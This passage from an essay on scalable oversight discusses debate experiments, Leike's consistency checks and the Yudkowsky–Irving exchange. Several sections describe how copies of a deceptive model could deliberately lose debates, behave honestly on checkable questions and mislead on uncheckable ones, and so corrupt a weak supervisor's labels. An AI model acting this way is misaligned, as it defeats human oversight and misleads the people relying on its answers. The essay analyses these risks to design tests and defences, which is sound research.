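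Lang and colleagues' experiments bear mainly on the assumption that verdicts are reliable, with a weak model in place of people. The debaters don't train during these experiments, so they don't move toward a best strategy.

### Deception inside the debate procedure

Debate needs equally skilled debaters, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, but they also share their beliefs, and presumably any aims they have. In the earlier example about the seasons, both copies made an honest mistake. A future model might instead know the right answer and aim to get the wrong one accepted. The copy on the true side could then argue badly on purpose. The copies wouldn't need to communicate to do this, since both would reason in the same way from the same question.

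Irving and colleagues' zero-sum game discourages a copy from deliberately losing, because it would give up reward. Lang and colleagues' debaters receive no reward, so they lack this incentive. The ensemble doesn't help much either, because averaging the four supervisors can't remove a deception that appears in all of their transcripts.

A weak supervisor could also misread a strategic transcript because of what it learned from honest ones. In the electromagnet debate, A had a good reply to B's objection about the iron core. A supervisor trained on thousands of honest debates will probably have learned that an unanswered objection is a sign of a wrong answer. This rule works as long as A always replies when it can, but if A leaves out the reply on purpose, it leads the supervisor to reject the correct answer.

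The ground-truth labels in the first half of the data offer some protection. If the debaters misled the supervisor as often there as in the second half, it would learn to discount the transcripts. To do real damage, they would have to argue honestly in the first half and misleadingly in the second. They couldn't do this in the experiment because Lang and colleagues split the items at random, and nothing in an item shows which half it belongs to. In real use, the first half would contain questions that people can answer and the second half questions that they can't, and a capable model could probably tell the two apart.

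The strong model wouldn't have to cheat often. Suppose it argues strategically on 5% of the 10,000 items in the second half and misleads the supervisor on half of those. That produces 250 wrong labels that would otherwise have been right, which lowers label accuracy by 2.5 points. The student's gain from debate on SciQ was only 1.1 points. The student is also a copy of the model that argued strategically for those answers, so it is unlikely to correct them. A test on held-back questions with known answers would not reveal the problem.

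Ansh Radhakrishnan raised the same difficulty in his post about combining the two approaches. He suggested testing oversight methods on checkable subjects that are as hard as the ones developers care about, such as designing secure cryptography, but warned that a scheming model could behave well on those and misbehave on others. He therefore proposed a separate worst-case test, in which one team trains copies of the strong model to undermine the method and another team has to show that the method still works on those copies. He thought this might be too harsh on weak-to-strong techniques, particularly those that examine a model's internals, because the attacking team could alter the internals in ways that a real scheming model couldn't. He also said it was unclear how anyone could become confident that these techniques work on scheming models, though he didn't consider this a fatal problem.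 A commenter expected some scalable oversight methods to pass such a test, but no weak-to-strong methods.

Lang and colleagues' set-up would suit a small version of this test. The attacking team could finetune Qwen-14B to debate honestly in the first half and, on a chosen 5% of items in the second half, to write transcripts that favor the wrong answer. The defending team wouldn't know which items were chosen, but it could change how it trains the supervisors or combines their labels. It would succeed if the student still beat one trained without debates.

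### Leike's consistency checks

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike objected to trusting generalization where nobody can check it, partly because superhuman models should be able to recognise when people are taking this "leap of faith". He wrote that this makes it "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". So a deceptive model has the most to gain on questions that people can't verify, and it may know which questions those are.

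His proposal is to compare what a model says with as many other sources as possible:

- its answers to the parts of a task, worked out separately and then put back together
- its own explanations and criticisms of its answer
- its answers to the same question in different words, from copies that can't exchange information
- the answers of copies that learned from human labels through weak-to-strong training
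- what researchers can tell from its internal workings
- the rules of logic and probability
- its own interpretation of the principles it is supposed to follow

A model that passes all of these checks is either telling the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each check raises how capable a model must be to lie successfully, and Leike aims to push that level above what the best models can do.

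Some of these checks would be easy to add to the debate procedure. A developer could ask the strong model how likely it is that the proposed answer is correct and, in a separate session, how likely it is that the answer is wrong. Replies of 0.9 and 0.4 would be inconsistent, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. Debates are harder to check this way, because a model assigned opposite sides in different debates contradicts itself by design.

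Lies about things with many consequences are the easiest to catch. A model that insists an electromagnet's core stays strongly magnetic without a current also has to explain why a scrapyard crane drops its load when the operator switches the current off. A false claim about something isolated, such as the result of a single unpublished experiment, is much easier to keep consistent. The checks also can't catch a falsehood that the model believes. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to pass a given set of checks, so a developer would have to estimate that again for each new model.

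### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, at the alignment conference ILIAD III, Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records that they began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond today's human institutions, or any much like them, and Irving raised his hand high in strong disagreement.

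Yudkowsky has argued for his view elsewhere, starting from how training works. Developers can train a model to do something if they can tell success from failure. They can run a program or play out a chess game, but they can't try out a plan for controlling a superintelligence and start again if it fails. If people reward the plans that seem good to them, they will get plans that seem good, whether or not those plans would work. He argues that handing the problem to an AI doesn't help, because one no cleverer than people would be stuck too, and one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust before somebody had solved it. On this view, debate only adds a second model that nobody can trust, and the judge still learns only what the two models reveal.

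Irving accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale, and that now is the right time to slow AI development. He trusts generalization less than many people at the AI companies do. While he was at Google DeepMind, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote racist poems. He expects a much bigger shift when models pass human ability, and all the data developers have comes from before that point.

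Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks researchers can study that shift before it happens. They can write down a mathematical model of an AI with superhuman but limited abilities and try to prove which oversight methods would work on it. They can also design small experiments around an obstacle they expect to meet later. The history of obfuscated arguments partly supports him. Barnes found the problem in debates between people, theorists then described it exactly, and prover-estimator debate now deals with part of it, although current models can't yet sustain more than a few turns of argument. Debate also gives him an answer to the point about plans that nobody can evaluate, because the judge has to evaluate only one small claim at the end.

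Leike responds differently to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would be either too weak to help or too dangerous. He conceded in 2023 that aligning superintelligence might be impossible, but thought automated researchers should do at least as well as human ones, because a developer can run far more of them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether questions about alignment can be reduced to claims that a person can check. Irving and colleagues gave an encouraging example from mathematics in 2018. Suppose two debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique. They admitted that most human reasoning relies instead on complex concepts that nobody can formalise. Whether a model will still behave well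 once it is far more capable than its supervisors seems to be a question that relies on such concepts, and nobody has yet shown how to break it into steps that simple.
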